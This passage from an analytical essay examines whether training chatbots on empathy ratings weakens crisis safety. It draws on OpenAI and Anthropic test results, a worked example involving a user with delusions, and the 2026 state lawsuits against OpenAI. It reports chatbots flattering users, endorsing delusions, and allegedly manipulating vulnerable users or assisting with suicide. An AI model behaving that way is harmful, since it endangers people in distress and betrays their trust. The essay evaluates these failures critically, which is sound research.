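The clinicians also disagreed with one another, reaching the same verdict on whether a reply was desirable in only 71% to 77% of cases. OpenAI describes this as fair reliability, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. If each clinician approved half of the replies, chance agreement would be 50%, and the observed agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If each approved 80%, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI's percentages therefore don't show that clinicians agree about safety any better than the experts in Kumar and colleagues' study agreed about empathy, where the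 median kappa was 0.58.

Even so, the clinicians' question was more useful because they judged directly whether a reply was acceptable for someone in danger, so nobody has to infer that from how kind the reply sounds.

### Why ordinary feedback misses crises

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 messages would include about five with such signs, so preference data collected from ordinary conversations would contain very few examples from which a reward model could learn how to handle these messages.

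User trials can also miss failures in crisis conversations. Suppose an update wins 52% of comparisons on ordinary messages but loses every comparison on the 0.05% of messages that suggest suicidal thoughts. It would still win 51.97% overall. It might even win some of the crisis comparisons, because a person in crisis may prefer the less safe reply.

OpenAI later tested safety summaries, which are intended to help ChatGPT recognise risk that becomes clear only over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. This was a good result for OpenAI because the summaries didn't make ordinary conversations worse, but a developer who added only features that users preferred would have had no reason to include them.

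### Warmth and pushback in Claude

In Anthropic's tests, the result varied with the kind of conversation. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model responded appropriately.

| Test | Opus 4.1 (older) | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm | 97.2 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 99.3 |
| Longer conversation about suicide or self-harm | 56 | 86 | 78 | – |
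| Taking over a real conversation about mental health, suicide or self-harm from an older model | 36 | 91 | 73 | – |
| Taking over a real conversation in which an older model may have been sycophantic | – | 10 | 16.5 | 37 |

Opus 4.1 scored almost perfectly on single messages but failed nearly half of the longer scenarios. Most empathy ratings cover single replies, so they would also miss this kind of failure. In the last two tests, the model was given the older model's replies as if they were its own, which made it harder for it to respond differently.

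Anthropic attributes the low scores in the last row to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which could feel excessive to users in testing. Anthropic reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5, which corrected fewer conversations. A developer following users' ratings would probably have made the same change.

The three models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that friendliness caused the lower score. Anthropic also used a broad set of older conversations rather than selecting those in which the older model had gone wrong. Some of these conversations may have needed little correction, which could partly explain why all the scores were low.

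In another test, a Claude model played out worrying scenarios over dozens of exchanges and a second model graded the replies. The three newer models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. Human reviewers checked some of the grades. Anthropic advises researchers against letting a model grade related models, and that concern would apply here if the grader was also a Claude model.

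In a 2026 study of personal guidance, Anthropic found that Opus 4.7, after training on data made to reduce sycophancy, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice. Sycophancy also fell in other kinds of advice. Anthropic added that it is still unclear what good AI guidance is or how to measure it.

Common Sense Media, an outside organisation that assesses technology for families, was less satisfied with Claude. It found that Claude provided crisis resources when users signalled suicidal thoughts or a serious emergency, but often misjudged whether to inform, listen or refer someone elsewhere. It recommends that teenagers not use Claude for emotional support. Anthropic requires users to be at least 18.

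### A crisis exchange, criterion by criterion

In an example OpenAI published with its October 2025 results, a frightened user believes aircraft are targeting them, stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The model's reply is more than 300 words long. It acknowledges the fear, states that no aircraft can take or insert thoughts, suggests exercises to calm the panic, and encourages the user to contact a professional, a friend or a crisis line. It ends with a question about which part feels most frightening.

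The table gives predicted scores for the parts of such a reply on two kinds of empathy measure. A reply earns points on EPITOME for expressing warmth, understanding and curiosity. For the other kind, an onlooker rates how validated the user would feel. The predictions are based on the wording of the instruments, and nobody has used them to score this reply.

| Part of the reply | Likely effect under EPITOME | Likely effect on a rating of how validated the user would feel |
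|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging that the user is scared and under stress | Raises the score for interpretations | Raises it |
| Declining to endorse the delusion | None | Could lower it, because the user hears that the belief is false |
| Asking what feels most frightening | Raises the score for explorations | Probably raises it |
| Asking directly about danger | Raises the score for explorations | Could lower it if the question seems intrusive or suspicious |
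| Directing the user to other help | None | Could lower it if the user feels dismissed |

A chatbot could instead reply, "That sounds terrifying. Anyone would be frightened if aircraft were taking their thoughts. What happens when they notice you?" This reply would probably get full marks for interpretations and explorations under EPITOME, even though it treats the delusion as fact. OpenAI's safer reply would score about as well on those two dimensions, so a developer would have no reason to prefer the safer reply based on the score.

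A sensible onlooker would probably recognise the delusion and choose the safer reply anyway, but the user might not. Someone who is sure that aircraft are stealing their thoughts may feel much better understood by a chatbot that agrees with them. In this situation, the user can be a worse judge than the onlooker of which reply to train on.

Empathy instruments differ in how they score questions about danger. EPITOME's coders would credit a specific question about the user's safety, while Kumar and colleagues' model judge would probably penalize it. But such questions are sometimes necessary. When someone reports a user at risk, Anthropic assesses how specific and imminent the risk of suicide is, which is difficult to learn without asking.

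OpenAI's example includes a crisis line but no direct question about whether the user might hurt themselves or anyone else. Some clinicians would consider that a serious omission, while others might prefer to calm the user first. Such differences may help explain why OpenAI's clinicians disagreed on about a quarter of replies.

Feelings can be separated from plans as well as from beliefs. If the bereaved sender said she planned to stop answering her family's calls, a reply could recognise that other people's sympathy exhausts her without agreeing that she should cut them off. A third-party rater scoring validation might prefer a reply that supports the decision, and so might the sender.

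### Studies that score both empathy and safety

In the PEER training experiment by Wang and colleagues, the chatbot's empathy score rose slightly while its safety score fell. Empathy may not have caused the fall, but a developer who tracked only the empathy score would have seen an improvement.

Patients' ratings of usefulness missed safety problems too, in the German study by Armbruster and colleagues.

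Other evidence suggests that empathy and safety can improve together. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm refused harmful requests about as often as before, although they made more factual errors. Anthropic thinks its newer models handle long conversations about suicide better partly because they can acknowledge a user's beliefs with empathy without reinforcing them. That is a developer's interpretation of its own results. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor OpenAI's reports a separate empathy score, so they can't show whether the replies that clinicians or software rated safest also sounded the most empathic.

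A developer can't infer a reply's warmth from whether it endorses a delusion, or the reverse. A warm reply may endorse the delusion, and a blunt reply that doesn't may drive the user away before they reach help.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their state courts. They mainly allege that the company called its products safe when they were harmful, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

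The states suing OpenAI cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was manipulating users to keep them engaged and make them dependent. Iowa alleges that the chatbots pretend to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people, as Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT has sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in parents, friends or the authorities.

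OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It acknowledged that no system can be perfect, pointed to parental controls and break reminders, and offered to work with states on industry-wide rules. It also told Levy that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average is weak evidence about the few who use it heavily or in a crisis.

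The suits are part of a larger set of legal actions:

- **Florida** sued OpenAI in June 2026. According to PPC Land, its complaint quotes OpenAI's own admission that GPT-4o had become too supportive and disingenuous.
- **A coalition of 42 states** subpoenaed OpenAI the same month for records on how it keeps users engaged and on sycophancy, among other subjects, as Harvey (2026) reported in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).
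- **Private plaintiffs** had 33 coordinated suits against the company by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).
- **California** has sued as well, but the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* centres on a cyberattack by OpenAI's AI agents, not on emotional conversations.

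Concern about sycophancy extends beyond OpenAI. A group of attorneys general wrote about it to 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and the makers of several companion chatbots.

In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), the plaintiff alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to promise that it would be "here with you" and would "understand". The complaint calls these phrases "engineered to mimic human empathy" without the judgement needed to recognise a life in crisis. But OpenAI's accounts of the April 2025 update describe a reward based on general approval, not on empathy scores.

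Even if the plaintiffs prove everything they allege, the cases can't isolate the effect of training on empathy ratings. People sue after something has gone badly wrong, so the suits don't include users who had similar conversations and were unharmed or helped. They also don't show what would have happened to the same person with a less warm chatbot. The plaintiffs blame many things at once, including sycophancy, weak safeguards, rushed testing and poor age checks. OpenAI has said that initial filings often leave out many factors and circumstances. The company has an interest in saying so, but the caution is fair for any one-sided account of a suicide or a breakdown.

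The number of suits adds less evidence than it seems to, because the eight states coordinated their actions and used the same lawyers. Bernard and Hendrix note that the complaints share long identical passages. A state could also win under consumer protection law by showing that OpenAI misled people about safety, and the court would not have to decide which part of the training caused the harm.

The cases may still produce useful evidence if the states obtain OpenAI's records of its reward signals and internal tests and those records become public. Researchers could then check whether changes that raised users' approval also made replies to people in distress worse. A cleaner test would have clinicians judge replies to the same difficult conversations from two versions of a model that differ only in whether training included an empathy reward. Developers could run that test before release,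 without exposing anyone in crisis to the worse version.
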